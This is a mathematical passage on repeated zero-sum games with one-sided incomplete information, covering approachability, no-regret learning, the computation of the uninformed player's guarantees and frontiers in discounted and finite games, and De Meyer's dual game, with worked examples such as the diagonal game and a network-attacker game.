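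| Number of states | Projection | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 35 |
| 100 | 40,000 | 231 |
| 10,000 | 4,000,000 | 461 |

*Exponential Weight Approachability, Applications to Calibration and Regret Minimization* reports the same contrast for targets that restrict each coordinate separately. The exponential method depends on the logarithm of the dimension, while Blackwell's classic strategy depends on a power of it.

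These are worst-case bounds, and the ranking can reverse in a particular game. In the three-column game, R = 4 and the exponential bound after 100 stages is about 0.24, compared with 0.8 for projection. But with η set for 100 stages, state a's weight exceeds 3/4 only when its balance is about 18.7 higher than state b's. Against constant Top, player 2 therefore plays Right five times before switching to Middle, then alternates between the two. The average after 100 stages is (1.04, 0.88), compared with exactly (1, 1) under the excess-weight rule. Because this game has only two states, player 2 has little reason to prefer the exponential rule.

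Player 2 can also use the prior to set the starting weights, instead of giving every state the same weight. The argument above then bounds the balance in state k by ln(1/p_k)/η + ηR²T/8. Averaging over the prior and choosing the best η, the expected cost is at most

cav u(p) + R √( H(p) / (2T) ), where H(p) = Σ_k p_k ln(1/p_k).

The entropy H(p) is at most ln|K| and is much smaller when one state is very likely. For two states with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 0.056, compared with ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when they are equally likely. But using the prior as the starting weights gives player 2 weaker protection in the unlikely state in a short game, and none in a state with prior probability zero. Equal starting weights are safer if player 2 doubts the prior.

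### The link to no-regret learning

The derivation above is an instance of a general connection between approachability and online learning. In online linear optimisation, a learner repeatedly chooses a point in a convex set and then sees a linear loss function. The learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed point in hindsight. A method has no regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds for every sequence of losses.

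To apply this to player 2's problem, suppose that a learning method chooses the weights q_t and earns q_t·r_t at each stage. The best fixed choice in hindsight would put all the weight on the state with the highest balance. The regret of the method is therefore

max_k B_{T,k} − Σ_t q_t·r_t.

Player 2 plays an optimal column of G(q_t), which keeps every term q_t·r_t at or below zero. The highest balance is therefore at most the regret, so any no-regret method for choosing the weights q_t gives player 2 a strategy that holds l. Multiplicative weights is one such method, with regret at most R√(T ln|K|/2).

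*Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) proves the connection for convex targets in general. A learning method chooses a direction, and the player picks an action that keeps the next vector in the corresponding half-space. The distance to the target is then at most a constant times the average regret. For the orthant, the directions are weights over states, and the player finds the action by solving G(q). The distance is the largest excess if the method picks directions from the probability vectors, and the Euclidean distance if it picks them from the non-negative vectors of length at most 1.

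Abernethy and colleagues also show the converse, that any method for approaching convex sets can solve a no-regret problem, by constructing a vector game whose average payoff reaches its target only if the regret vanishes. Blackwell had observed in the 1950s that his theorem yields a no-regret method for choosing among finitely many actions, much like the one James Hannan published in 1957.

The regret in this argument is about the choice of weights, and player 2 may still have large regret about the columns. Suppose player 1 tosses a fair coin between the rows of the diagonal game. Player 2 would have lost nothing by always playing Right in state a, or Left in state b. But at each stage player 2's expected losses in the two states add up to 1/2, so the average loss must be at least 1/4 in one of them. Player 2 therefore has no strategy that gives low regret about the columns in both states,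 and can only guarantee bounds on the losses such as (1/4, 1/4).

### What work from 2026 adds

In *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction*, Hu, Tian and Yang (2026) study a player who must approach several sets at once with the same actions. They show that two sets may each be approachable alone but not together. In the diagonal game, for example, player 2 can hold the cost to 0 in either state but not in both at once.

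Hu and colleagues' sufficient condition is that, for any choice of one half-space around each set and any weights over the sets, the player has an action that satisfies the half-spaces on average under those weights. With one state per set, this is the familiar requirement that u(q) ≤ l·q for every q. They thus extend the method of solving an average game from player 2's problem, which has a single-number payoff and an upper bound in each state, to problems in which each criterion has its own vector payoff and target.

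A different rule for the weights follows from *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent*. Gradient equilibrium requires the average of a sequence of gradients to tend to zero, and the paper shows how to turn any method that achieves this into an approachability strategy. With projected gradient descent and the orthant as target, player 2 keeps a score θ_k for each state, starts all the scores at zero and updates them by

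θ_k ← max(θ_k + r_k, 0).

The weights are the scores divided by their sum. Since θ_k is never negative, player 2 does not carry forward credit from stages in which a state's cost was low. The sum of the squared scores grows by at most L² per stage, where L bounds the length of the adjusted cost vectors. Each score is at least as high as the corresponding balance, so no average excess is more than L/√T.

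Player 2 can use either this rule or the excess-weight rule without knowing the length of the game or a bound on the payoffs. For an orthant, the excess-weight rule satisfies the same L/√T bound in expectation. Discarding credit can even hurt player 2. Against constant Top in the three-column game, state a's balance rises to 4 under the new rule, but to at most 1 under the excess-weight rule. The new rule is useful to player 2 mainly as another simple update with the same worst-case order.

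In *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability*, Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2026) revive a method by Bernstein and Shimkin that avoids projection. At each stage the player solves a zero-sum game to find an action and the opponent's worst mixed action, then computes a good reply to that mixed action. The reply produces a point in the target. The player steers the average vector towards the average of these points, which keeps its distance from the target within 2B/√T, where B bounds the length of the vectors. The method is useful when the target has a complicated shape. But player 2 can project onto an orthant by capping each coordinate, so avoiding projection saves little computation there.

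*High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) gives a method that uses forecasts of the opponent's next action. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the rounds with the same forecast, outcomes occur with roughly the predicted frequencies. Player 2 could use calibrated forecasts of the next row and play a mixed column that would keep every cost within l if the forecast were correct. Player 1 cannot exploit these forecasts the way it could exploit the earlier attempts to infer the state, because they concern rows, which player 2 observes, and the calibration holds against any opponent.

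For forecasts over d possible outcomes, Fishelson and Mohri's method reaches error ε in a number of rounds equal to d raised to a power of order 1/ε. This is polynomial in d for any fixed accuracy, which improves on earlier calibration methods. For player 2's basic problem, however, the forecasts offer no faster guarantee than multiplicative weights, which bring the average payoff within ε of an orthant after about R² ln|K|/(2ε²) stages. Fishelson and Mohri cite work showing that a conversion between such problems can preserve convergence but lose the best possible rate, so the equivalence theorems do not imply that all these methods are equally fast.

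### Computing l before play

At each stage, player 2 only has to solve one zero-sum table. The harder computation is finding l, which player 2 must do before the first stage.

Gilpin and Sandholm start from the value. A point on the graph of cav u is an average of at most |K| + 1 points on the graph of u, so they write cav u(p) as

max Σ_s λ_s u(q^s), subject to Σ_s λ_s q^s = p,

with |K| + 1 unknown beliefs q^s and unknown weights λ_s that add up to 1. This program is not convex, because the constraint multiplies unknown weights by unknown beliefs. In addition, u has no general formula, and each value u(q^s) is itself the solution of a linear program. General methods for non-convex problems offer little hope, so Gilpin and Sandholm restrict the beliefs to the grid described in the previous section.

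The beliefs are then fixed and only the weights are unknown, so the problem is linear. With C steps along each side of the grid, the method solves at most (C + 1)^|K| linear programs for the values of u, and one more with at most that many variables. Gilpin and Sandholm give these complexity bounds but no run times.

For payoffs between 0 and 1, they set C to about 1/ε for an error of ε. Their proof assumes that u changes by no more than the largest change in any one state's probability, which can fail with four or more states. Suppose the payment is always 1 in two states and always 0 in the other two. Adding 0.01 to the probability of each of the first two states and subtracting 0.01 from each of the others raises u by 0.02, twice the change in any one state's probability. A grid with |K|/(2ε) steps is always fine enough, because every belief then lies among grid points where u is within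 ε of its value at that belief. The computation is still polynomial for a fixed number of states.

The solution gives player 1 an explicit splitting strategy, but player 2's strategy has no such short description. Gilpin and Sandholm give a procedure for player 2 that takes a supporting vector from the dual of the grid program and applies the excess-weight rule after each stage. Both strategies are for long-run average payoffs, and discounted games need a different computation.

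### The difficulty of testing a guarantee

Player 2 might prefer to propose a vector l and check whether it is a guarantee. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *Approachability in repeated games*, proved the NP-hardness result mentioned earlier, which holds even when the target is an orthant.

For a given q, the test is easy, since player 2 only has to compute u(q) and compare it with l·q. The difficulty lies in searching over all q. To prove that l is too low, one must find weights q and a mixed row x such that

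Σ_k q_k (G^k(x, j) − l_k) > 0 for every column j.

If either q or x is fixed, these inequalities are linear in the other. When both are unknown, each inequality contains products of unknowns.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that such systems can encode 3-satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list of three-part logical clauses. In the terms used here, their construction has two states and two rows for each logical variable, and one column for each variable and each clause. A variable is true or false depending on the relative weights of its two states. Player 1 can exclude the orthant exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses, so a fast general test would also solve 3-satisfiability quickly.

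The construction needs many states. For a fixed number of states, Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an approximate test that checks a finite set of directions and solves a linear program for each. Given two margins, the test shows either that player 1 can exclude the target enlarged by the smaller margin or that player 2 can approach the target enlarged by the larger one. Player 2 can repeat the test to estimate the smallest achievable distance from the target. The running time is polynomial in the size of the tables and the required accuracy, but exponential in the number of states, as with Gilpin and Sandholm's grid. Mannor and Tsitsiklis left open whether an exact test is hard when the number of states, rows or columns is fixed.

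Player 2 can still use a vector that has not passed any test. Let s be its largest shortfall, the maximum of u(q) − l·q over all q, or zero if that maximum is negative. In the derivation for multiplicative weights, each weighted adjusted cost is then at most s instead of zero, so the excess in every state is at most

s + R √( ln|K| / (2T) ).

As with Blackwell's strategy, player 2 does not need to know the shortfall in advance. Solving G(q_t) to choose a column also gives u(q_t), and if u(q_t) exceeds l·q_t, player 2 learns that l is too low. But q_t depends on player 1's rows, so player 2 may never learn this if player 1 does not exploit the shortfall.

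## Building the frontier when the game is short or discounted

The guarantees described so far concern late averages. They allow an excess of order 1/√T, and the excess-weight rule lets player 2 open with any column, because one stage hardly affects a long average. In a three-stage game it does. Early stages also matter in a discounted game, which never ends but gives later stages less weight. For a discount factor β between 0 and 1, the cost in state k is the expected value of

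(1 − β) Σ_t β^(t−1) G^k(i_t, j_t),

where the factor 1 − β makes the weights add up to 1. The first stage has two thirds of the weight when β = 1/3. When β = 0.9, the first ten stages together have about 65%.

In the diagonal game with an even prior and β = 1/3, if player 1 opens with the row that fits the state, player 2's expected loss in the first stage is 1/2 whichever column player 2 picks. Later losses are never negative, so the expected total is at least 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3, and player 2 cannot achieve the long-run guarantee (1/4, 1/4). If player 2 aims for it anyway and happens to open with Left, the total loss in state a is at least 2/3 when player 1 opens with Top.

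The test for a guarantee changes accordingly. Let v_β(q) be the value of the discounted game when the prior is q. Player 2 can hold l exactly when

l·q ≥ v_β(q) for every probability vector q.

The condition is necessary because player 1 can secure v_β(q) at prior q. It is sufficient because the guarantees form a closed convex set that extends upward without limit, and the lowest q-weighted sum on that set is v_β(q). The same test works for a game of T stages, with v_T in place of v_β. Player 1's splitting strategy secures cav u at any horizon, so neither value is below cav u, and any guarantee player 2 has in a short or discounted game is also available in the long run. Unlike u, v_β is not the value of a single average table, so player 2 needs another way to find the frontier.

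### Adding one stage at a time

In *Regret Minimization in Repeated Games*, Kamble, Loiseau and Walrand (2016) build the frontier backwards from the end of the game. The approach comes from Kamble's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Games with vector payoffs*. Kamble and colleagues published the approach in *Operations Research* in 2024.

Suppose player 2 already knows the frontier V of total costs for a game of T stages. To find the frontier for T + 1 stages, player 2 goes through these steps:

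1. Choose a mixed column y for the first stage.
2. For each row i that player 1 might play, choose a vector Q(i) from V as a promise about the remaining T stages.
3. For each state k, compute the worst case, max over i of [ G^k(i, y) + Q_k(i) ].
4. Repeat this for all possible choices of y and the promises, and keep only the vectors that no other vector dominates.

The construction starts with a game of no stages, whose frontier is the zero vector. Step 3 takes the maximum separately for each state because player 1 has a separate plan for each. Player 2 sees the row i, so the promise Q(i) can depend on it, but all components of Q(i) must come from one continuation strategy.

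Player 2 can forget its own past columns because it gains nothing by making a promise depend on the column it drew. Player 1 chooses the row without seeing that draw, so only the average promise over player 2's columns matters, and by convexity V contains a vector at least as good as this average in every state.

The vectors from step 3 may not form a convex set, and keeping only the undominated ones also fixes this problem. In one of Kamble and colleagues' examples, the vectors form a V from (2, 2) down to (3, 1) and back up to (4, 2). The second arm is dominated, and the remaining segment is the frontier of a convex set. They prove that the undominated vectors always form such a frontier, so player 2 can apply the step again.

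### Two and three stages of the diagonal game

With one stage left, player 2 has nothing to react to and can only choose a fixed mixture of columns. These mixtures secure the points on the line l_a + l_b = 1, so that line is the frontier.

For two stages, let player 2 start with a fair coin, then promise (1/4, 3/4) after Top and (3/4, 1/4) after Bottom. The total costs are:

| | State a | State b |
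|---|---|---|
| Player 1 starts with Top | 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 | 0 + 3/4 = 3/4 |
| Player 1 starts with Bottom | 0 + 3/4 = 3/4 | 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 |

The worst total is 3/4 in each state, or 3/8 per stage. This is the two-stage block from earlier, now built from promises.

Trying every y and every pair of promises gives the whole two-stage frontier. In total costs, it is the broken line from (0, 2) through (1/2, 1) and (1, 1/2) to (2, 0). If state a has probability below 1/3, the point with the lowest expected cost is (2, 0), which player 2 reaches by playing Left at both stages. At these probabilities, reacting to player 1's first row doesn't help player 2, but in a long game it would, unless state b were certain.

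The corners are also the promises player 2 needs in a three-stage game. Player 2 first tosses a fair coin, then promises (1/2, 1) if player 1 chose Top and (1, 1/2) if player 1 chose Bottom. The total is then 1 in each state, or 1/3 per stage, whatever player 1 does. The equal guarantee falls from 1/2 in the one-stage game to 3/8 with two stages and 1/3 with three, and it approaches 1/4 as the game gets longer.

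These promises suit priors other than player 2's initial one. For instance, the vector (1/2, 1) is optimal in the two-stage game when state a has a probability between 1/2 and 2/3. Player 2 needs the rest of the frontier even to compute the best vector for an even prior. Kamble and colleagues can use dynamic programming because they cover all priors at once.

### Why the discounted frontier is unique

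In a discounted game there is no last stage to start from. The game after the first stage is a copy of the whole game, so the frontier must reproduce itself. With the weights above, step 3 becomes

max over i of [ (1 − β) G^k(i, y) + β Q_k(i) ],

and the promises come from the very frontier that player 2 is trying to find.

To show that exactly one frontier has this property, Kamble and colleagues define a distance between frontiers. Let e(U, V) be the smallest ε ≥ 0 such that, for every vector in U, some vector in V exceeds it by at most ε in every state. The distance between U and V is the larger of e(U, V) and e(V, U). For example, the one-stage frontier of the diagonal game is 1/4 away from its long-run frontier, because the closest substitute on the one-stage line for the long-run vector (1/4, 1/4) is (1/2, 1/2). The two-stage frontier, in costs per stage, is 1/8 away from the long-run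 frontier.

Suppose U and V are ε apart, and player 2 adds a discounted stage in front of each. In any plan that uses promises from U, player 2 can replace each promise with its substitute from V. Each promised cost rises by at most ε, and promises have weight β, so each worst-case cost rises by at most βε. The same holds with U and V exchanged. Adding a stage therefore multiplies the distance between any two frontiers by at most β.

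A step that shrinks all distances in this way is called a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is exactly one frontier that the step leaves unchanged, and repeating the step from any starting frontier converges to that fixed point. The theorem also requires that every sequence of frontiers whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another converges to a frontier, which Kamble and colleagues prove for this distance. If all losses lie between 0 and 1 and we start from the zero vector, the frontier after n steps is within β^n of the fixed point. With β = 0.9, 44 steps bring it within 0.01.

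The fixed point is also the frontier of the actual game. If player 2 follows the recursion for T stages and then plays arbitrarily, the later stages add at most β^T to any cost, and this bound goes to zero as T grows.

The diagonal game with β = 1/3 has a simple solution at an even prior. Player 2 tosses a fair coin at the first stage, then promises (0, 1) after Top by playing Right forever, and (1, 0) after Bottom by playing Left forever. In state b, if player 1 opens with Bottom, he gets 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3 from the first stage and nothing afterwards. If he bluffs with Top, he gets nothing at first and then 1 at every later stage, which also totals 1/3. State a is symmetric. Player 2 thus holds player 1 to (1/3, 1/3), which matches what player 1 can secure by revealing the state. Treating player 1's first move as truthful led to the worst possible long-run result, (1, 1), but it is optimal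 here because the gains from a successful bluff come too late.

The contraction argument requires β to be below 1. Kamble and colleagues call the extension to long-run averages "much less straightforward". A finite game doesn't need the contraction argument, but player 2 has to keep track of how many stages are left.

### A strategy whose memory is a point on the frontier

The recursion also gives player 2's strategy. Player 2 starts at the chosen point of the frontier. Each point comes with a mixed column and, for every row, another promised point on the same frontier. Player 2 plays the mixed column, sees player 1's row, moves to the promised point for that row and repeats. Player 2 has to remember only the current point.

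This resembles player 1's optimal strategy, which depends on the past only through player 2's belief. But the belief moves by Bayes' rule, whereas the solution of the recursion determines how player 2's point moves, so player 2 can track the point without knowing player 1's strategy.

Kamble and colleagues find one such strategy exactly. Each day player 2 follows one of two experts, exactly one of whom is right, and loses 1 by following the wrong one. The two criteria are player 2's regrets about the experts, where the regret about an expert is player 2's loss minus the loss from always following that expert. For β = 1/2 the frontier, scaled by 1 − β as above, is the curve

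√l_1 + √l_2 = 1.

This also happens to be the long-run frontier of the diagonal game, although in the expert problem the player can drive both average regrets to zero in the long run.

To hold the point (x, (1 − √x)²) with x at most 1/4, player 2 follows expert 2 with probability 2x. If expert 1 is wrong, player 2 replaces x with 4x. If expert 2 is wrong, player 2 follows expert 1 forever. On the other half of the curve, the experts exchange roles. Starting from x = 1/64, player 2 follows expert 2 with probability 1/32, then 1/8 after one mistake by expert 1, 1/2 after a second, and always after a third. Starting from the equal point (1/4, 1/4), player 2 tosses a coin to choose an expert on the first day and then always follows the expert who was right that day, much as in the diagonal game with β = 1/3.

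### Approximating the frontier with linear programs

An exact solution like this is rare. For other games, Kamble and colleagues store only a finite number of points. They draw parallel lines through the space of cost vectors, each in the direction in which all costs rise equally, and find the lowest achievable vector on each line. With N steps per side of the grid, there are

|K| (N + 1)^(|K|−1) − (|K| − 1)

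lines, or 2N + 1 for two states. Adding a stage takes one linear program per line. A promise may fall between stored points, in which case player 2 picks one of at most |K| neighbouring points at random, with probabilities that average to the promise.

When costs lie between 0 and 1, the computed frontier after n rounds is within

(1/N) · (1 − β^n)/(1 − β) + β^n

of the true one. The first term comes from the grid and the second from stopping after n rounds. The strategy read off the grid has a weaker bound, because a small error in the promises can recur at every stage. Its largest term is about 2/(N(1 − β)²), so N has to grow with the square of 1/(1 − β).

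For β = 0.9, Kamble and colleagues use N = 201 and n = 44, which puts the computed frontier within 0.06 of the true one. With the same numbers, the bound for the strategy is about 1.05, which guarantees nothing because no loss can exceed 1. The evidence for the strategy comes from simulation.

The paper applies the theory to the uninformed player and presents the procedure as the first to approximate player 2's optimal strategy, but it gives no numerical example for this case, since all its simulations concern experts. For two experts and β = 0.9, the computed frontier gives an upper bound of about 0.92 on the optimal total regret. The exponential-weights method with discounted losses guarantees √(ln 2 / (2(1 − β²))), or about 1.35. A strategy by Gravin, Peres and Sivan, which is optimal for a related problem where the game ends at a random time, guarantees about 1.15.

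In 10,000 simulated games of 100 days, the computed strategy had clearly lower regret than the other two methods against two of three opponents. It had about the same regret against the third, who tossed a fair coin to decide which expert would be wrong. A version with 41 stored points did about as well as one with 403. The simulations suggest that the general error bound is far too loose, though tests against three chosen opponents cannot establish a worst case. With three experts the grid was coarser, with 1,321 points, and the computed strategy clearly beat the other two methods against only one of the three opponents.

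### Tracking the remaining allowance

Li and Shamma's *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* (2017) computes player 2's strategy without storing a frontier. For a game of T stages, it uses one linear program, whose unknowns are a probability distribution over columns after each possible sequence of past rows and a bound on player 2's loss in each state. The program minimises the sum of these bounds, weighted by the states' prior probabilities.

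Their example has two channels, one with capacity 3 and the other with capacity 1. A network (player 1) knows which is which and uses one channel at each stage. An attacker (player 2) either blocks a channel, at a cost of 1, or merely observes, and can see which channel the network uses but not how much gets through. If channel 1 has the high capacity, the attacker's costs are:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Observe |
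|---|---|---|---|
| Network uses channel 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Network uses channel 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The other state swaps the channels. For three stages and an even prior, the attacker's program has 23 variables and 44 constraints, and the network's has 35 and 65. Both give a total cost of 6.57, and 5,000 simulated games averaged 6.58. The cost per stage is therefore 2.19, compared with 2.5 in a single stage and 2 in the long run, where u reaches its maximum at the even prior.

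In the computed strategy, the attacker first blocks each channel with probability 1/2, then raises this only to 0.54 for the channel that the network has just used. If the network uses the same channel twice, the attacker blocks it with probability 0.68 at the last stage and observes with probability 0.28. By then the cost is already high in the state where that channel is the good one, and the attacker concentrates on limiting the cost in that state.

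The program grows quickly with the horizon. Ten stages of this game take 3,071 variables for the attacker, and twenty take more than three million. For discounted games, Li and Shamma therefore replace the history with a vector that has one number per state. Let R_k be the discounted cost that player 2 can still afford in state k, starting from R = l. After playing the mixed column y and seeing row i, player 2 updates it to

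R_k ← ( R_k − (1 − β) G^k(i, y) ) / β.

The subtraction takes the latest stage's payoff out of the allowance, and the division by β rescales the remainder to the units of the game that now begins. Li and Shamma store −R, which they call the anti-discounted regret, and justify using it with Bernard De Meyer's dual game, the subject of the next section.

Solving (1 − β) G^k(i, y) + β Q_k(i) = l_k for Q_k(i) shows that the updated allowance is also the largest promise the recursion permits. In the diagonal game with β = 1/3, l = (1/3, 1/3) and a coin toss for the first column, the update gives (0, 1) after Top and (1, 0) after Bottom, as before. The two methods therefore use essentially the same memory, but they choose the next column differently. Kamble and colleagues look it up in a table computed before play, while Li and Shamma solve a new linear program at each stage that looks N + 1 stages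 ahead and minimizes the largest overrun of the allowance.

Li and Shamma bound the resulting excess loss by 2β/(1 − β) times the error from cutting the game off after N stages. That error is at most β^N times the largest value of the game. Their proof assumes the ideal starting allowance, but the algorithm takes its allowance from the N-stage program. Correcting for this difference adds at most twice the cut-off error, so the total excess is at most 2β^N/(1 − β) times the largest value.

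Li and Shamma test the method on the network game with β = 0.3. Cut off after four stages, the game has a value of 2.24 at the even prior. This fits the full game well, because the network can secure 0.7 · 2.5 + 0.3 · 5/3 = 2.25 by revealing the good channel at once. They report an expected payoff range of 1.96 to 2.59, but their formulas give a narrower range for a four-stage cut-off, about 2.21 to 2.27. The average over 100 simulated games was 2.35, and an error of 0.1 is unremarkable with so few games. Both players used their computed strategies, so the simulations do not test how the attacker would fare against the most damaging reply.

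Which method is practical depends on the game. With β = 0.9, two rows, costs between 0 and 1 and a permitted excess of 0.01, Li and Shamma's bound requires looking more than 70 stages ahead, which means more than 10^21 sequences of rows. For two states, Kamble and colleagues' bound requires about 42,000 stored points, which is large but feasible. With many states and heavy discounting, Li and Shamma's method is the more practical one, because their program grows only linearly with the number of states, while Kamble and colleagues' grid grows exponentially.

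### What happens to Blackwell's either-or result

In the long run, either player 2 can approach a closed convex set or player 1 can exclude it. Kamble and colleagues show that this fails for expected costs in a finite game, even with a single state and a single stage. Let Left and Right cost 0 and 1 in the top row and 1/4 and 1/2 in the bottom row, and suppose player 2 wants an expected cost of exactly 0.4. Player 2 would have to play Left with probability 0.6 against Top but 0.4 against Bottom, so no single mixture of columns works against both rows. Player 1 cannot exclude 0.4 either. Against any mixed row, Left costs at most 1/4 and Right at least 1/2, so player 2 can mix them to get an expected cost of exactly 0.4.

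Discounting causes the same failure for the orthants that matter to player 2. In the diagonal game with β = 1/3, player 2 cannot keep the costs within the bounds (0.3, 0.3), because the expected cost at an even prior is at least 1/3. But player 1 cannot exclude these bounds in Blackwell's vector game, where player 1 has one plan for all coordinates. This is because if player 2 knew that the next row would be Top with probability x, playing Left with probability 1 − x would keep the expected cost at x(1 − x) in both coordinates, which is at most 1/4. Blackwell's strategy compensates for not knowing x by correcting past errors, but under heavy discounting the later stages carry too little weight for the corrections to work.

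The either-or result remains true for orthants if player 1 may use the state. When player 2 cannot hold l, some prior q has v_β(q) > l·q, and a strategy of player 1 that is optimal at q breaks at least one bound, as in the long-run proof. In that proof, player 1 could use the same mixed row in every state. But against (0.3, 0.3) with β = 1/3, player 1 has to play differently in the two states, and can do so by revealing the state at the first stage.

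## The dual game and the cost of a short horizon

*Repeated Games, Duality and the Central Limit Theorem* (De Meyer, 1996) introduced a construction that replaces the prior with a list of prices to describe how the uninformed player behaves in a game of fixed length. Li and Shamma's update of the remaining allowance comes from this construction, which also helps to explain how much more player 2 pays in a short game than in a long one.

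### Charging player 1 for the state

In the dual game, player 1, rather than chance, chooses the state. Before the first stage, both players see a vector x with one number per state. Player 1 secretly picks a state k and pays player 2 x_k, and then they play the table G^k for T stages as usual. Player 1's payoff is player 2's average cost minus x_k. Let w_T(x) be the value of this game.

Recall that C_k(τ) is the worst average cost that player 2's strategy τ allows in state k. Against τ, player 1 picks the state where this cost exceeds the charge by the most, so

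w_T(x) = min over τ of max over k of [ C_k(τ) − x_k ].

The dual value w_T(x) is the smallest number c such that player 2 can hold the cost in every state k to x_k + c, so x is a guarantee for the T-stage game exactly when w_T(x) ≤ 0. In the two-stage diagonal game with zero charges, for example, the dual value is 3/8, because (3/8, 3/8) is the lowest guarantee with equal coordinates.

The test for guarantees in the previous section links w_T to the ordinary value v_T. Player 2 can hold x_k + c in every state exactly when x·q + c ≥ v_T(q) for every probability vector q. The smallest such c is therefore

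w_T(x) = max over q of [ v_T(q) − x·q ].

Mathematicians call this relation Fenchel conjugacy. One can describe a concave function by its height at each point, or by the flat surfaces that touch its graph from above. For a surface with height x·q at q, the conjugate w_T(x) is the distance one must raise it until it just clears the graph. (If w_T(x) is negative, one must lower it.) These surfaces determine a concave function completely, so the relation also works in reverse:

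v_T(p) = min over x of [ w_T(x) + x·p ].

This follows from the first formula, which gives w_T(x) + x·p ≥ v_T(p) for every x. If x is a supporting vector of v_T at p, its surface touches the graph at p without being raised. Then w_T(x) = 0 and x·p = v_T(p), so the minimum is attained at x.

Now let x attain that minimum for the actual prior p, and let τ be optimal for player 2 in the dual game at x. Then C_k(τ) ≤ x_k + w_T(x) in every state, and weighting by the prior gives

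Σ_k p_k C_k(τ) ≤ x·p + w_T(x) = v_T(p).

So τ is also optimal in the original game. Conversely, if τ is optimal at p in the original game, it is optimal in the dual game whose charges are its own worst costs C_k(τ). Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton (2014), in *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information: the dependent case*, note that a strategy within ε of optimal in the dual game at the right x is also within ε of optimal in the original.

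### A recursion that player 2 can use

Renault gives the usual recursive formula for v_T, which splits the payoff into the first stage and a continuation game that starts from the belief after player 1's first row. Player 1 knows the probabilities behind each row, so player 1 can compute the new belief and build an optimal strategy from the formula, but player 2 cannot compute that belief. In *Duality and optimal strategies in the finitely repeated zero-sum games*, De Meyer and Marino (2005) study games where both players have private information and describe the usual proof of the corresponding formula as "in a sense non constructive". The proof shows that the players cannot do better than the formula, but it does not show how they can do as well.

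The dual game has a recursion that avoids beliefs. Suppose that T + 1 stages remain and that player 2 opens with the mixed column y, then follows row i with the T-stage strategy τ_i. In total rather than average payoffs, the most that player 1 can get is

max over k of max over i of [ G^k(i, y) + T C_k(τ_i) − (T + 1) x_k ].

The two maxima can change places. Player 2 then faces a separate problem after each row i, which is to choose τ_i so that the largest of the remaining terms is as small as possible. This is a T-stage dual game with the charges

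x^i = ( (T + 1) x − g(i, y) ) / T,

where g(i, y) is the vector of expected costs in the different states. Hence

(T + 1) w_{T+1}(x) = min over y of max over i of T w_T(x^i).

The exchange of maxima fails in the original game because a sum weighted by the prior replaces the maximum over states. States a and b may have different worst rows, so the sum does not reduce to one continuation problem per row.

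To play the T-stage game optimally, player 2 takes these steps:

1. Before play, choose a supporting vector x of v_T at the prior.
2. Play a mixed column y that attains the minimum in the recursion.
3. After seeing row i, replace x by x^i, reduce the number of remaining stages by one and return to step 2.

The update uses only the old charges, the mixed column and the observed row, all of which player 2 knows. In the two-stage diagonal game, the new charges are the promises from the frontier construction, (1/4, 3/4) after Top and (3/4, 1/4) after Bottom. The vector x is thus a guarantee, which player 2 revises after every row. The main difficulty is computing w_T before play begins.

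Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton prove the recursion for arbitrary stage weights, including discounting, and for two-sided private information. If the players' private information is correlated, player 2 must also track what player 2's own moves have revealed and a further weight for each state. De Meyer and Marino had treated the independent case, where this extra weight is unnecessary.

Others had worked on strategies for the finite game before De Meyer, including Heuer in *On optimal strategies in repeated zero-sum games with lack of information* (1990). In 1992 Heuer published strategies for T-stage games with private information on both sides, building on Mertens and Zamir's description of the limit value. The error of these strategies tends to zero as T grows, but they need not be optimal for any particular T, whereas De Meyer's are exactly optimal for the given length.

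### How much a finite horizon can cost

For every prior and every T,

cav u(p) ≤ v_T(p) ≤ cav u(p) + (M/√T) Σ_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)),

where M is the largest absolute entry in the tables. The lower bound comes from player 1's splitting strategy, and the upper bound from the earlier argument in which player 2 knows player 1's strategy and plays well against the correct belief p_t. Renault also proves the two facts on which that argument rests: the extra cost depends on how far the belief moves, and the belief cannot keep moving by much.

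Let x^k be the mixed row that player 1 uses next in state k, and x̄ its average under the belief p_t. Using x^k in each state instead of x̄ raises player 2's expected cost by at most M times

Σ_k p_{t,k} Σ_i |x^k(i) − x̄(i)|.

By Bayes' rule, this equals the expected movement of the belief at that stage, summed over the states. Player 1 therefore reveals information exactly as much as the choice of row depends on it.

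Because the expected belief at the next stage equals the current belief, the expected squared change in the probability of state k at each stage equals the increase in the expected value of p_{t,k}². These increases add up to at most p_k − p_k², since a squared probability never exceeds the probability. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected absolute change, averaged over T stages, is at most √(p_k(1 − p_k)/T). Summing over the states gives the bound on the extra cost.

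In short versions of the diagonal game with an even prior, the exact values are much lower than the upper bound of 1/4 + 1/√T.

| Stages | Exact value | General upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 9/28 ≈ 0.321 | 0.75 |

Renault notes that v_T never rises as T grows. Player 2 can therefore keep the expected payoff at or below 1/2 for every T, and the general bound improves on this only when T exceeds 16.

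In games of up to three stages, player 1 can attain the exact value by concealing the state until the last stage. With four stages, player 1 does better by revealing a little information in the first stage, playing Top with probability 4/7 in state a and 3/7 in state b. Concealing the state until the last stage would give only 5/16, or about 0.313.

Even for large T, the excess in this game is much smaller than 1/√T. The general proof ignores what player 1 loses later by moving the belief. Here u(p) = p(1 − p), so a movement with mean square e² lowers the expected value of u by e² at every later stage. It raises the cost at its own stage by at most 2e. With m stages still to come, the net gain is at most 2e − me², which is never more than 1/m. At the last stage the gain is at most 1. Adding these up, the excess over 1/4 is at most

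(1/T) · ( 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T − 1) ),

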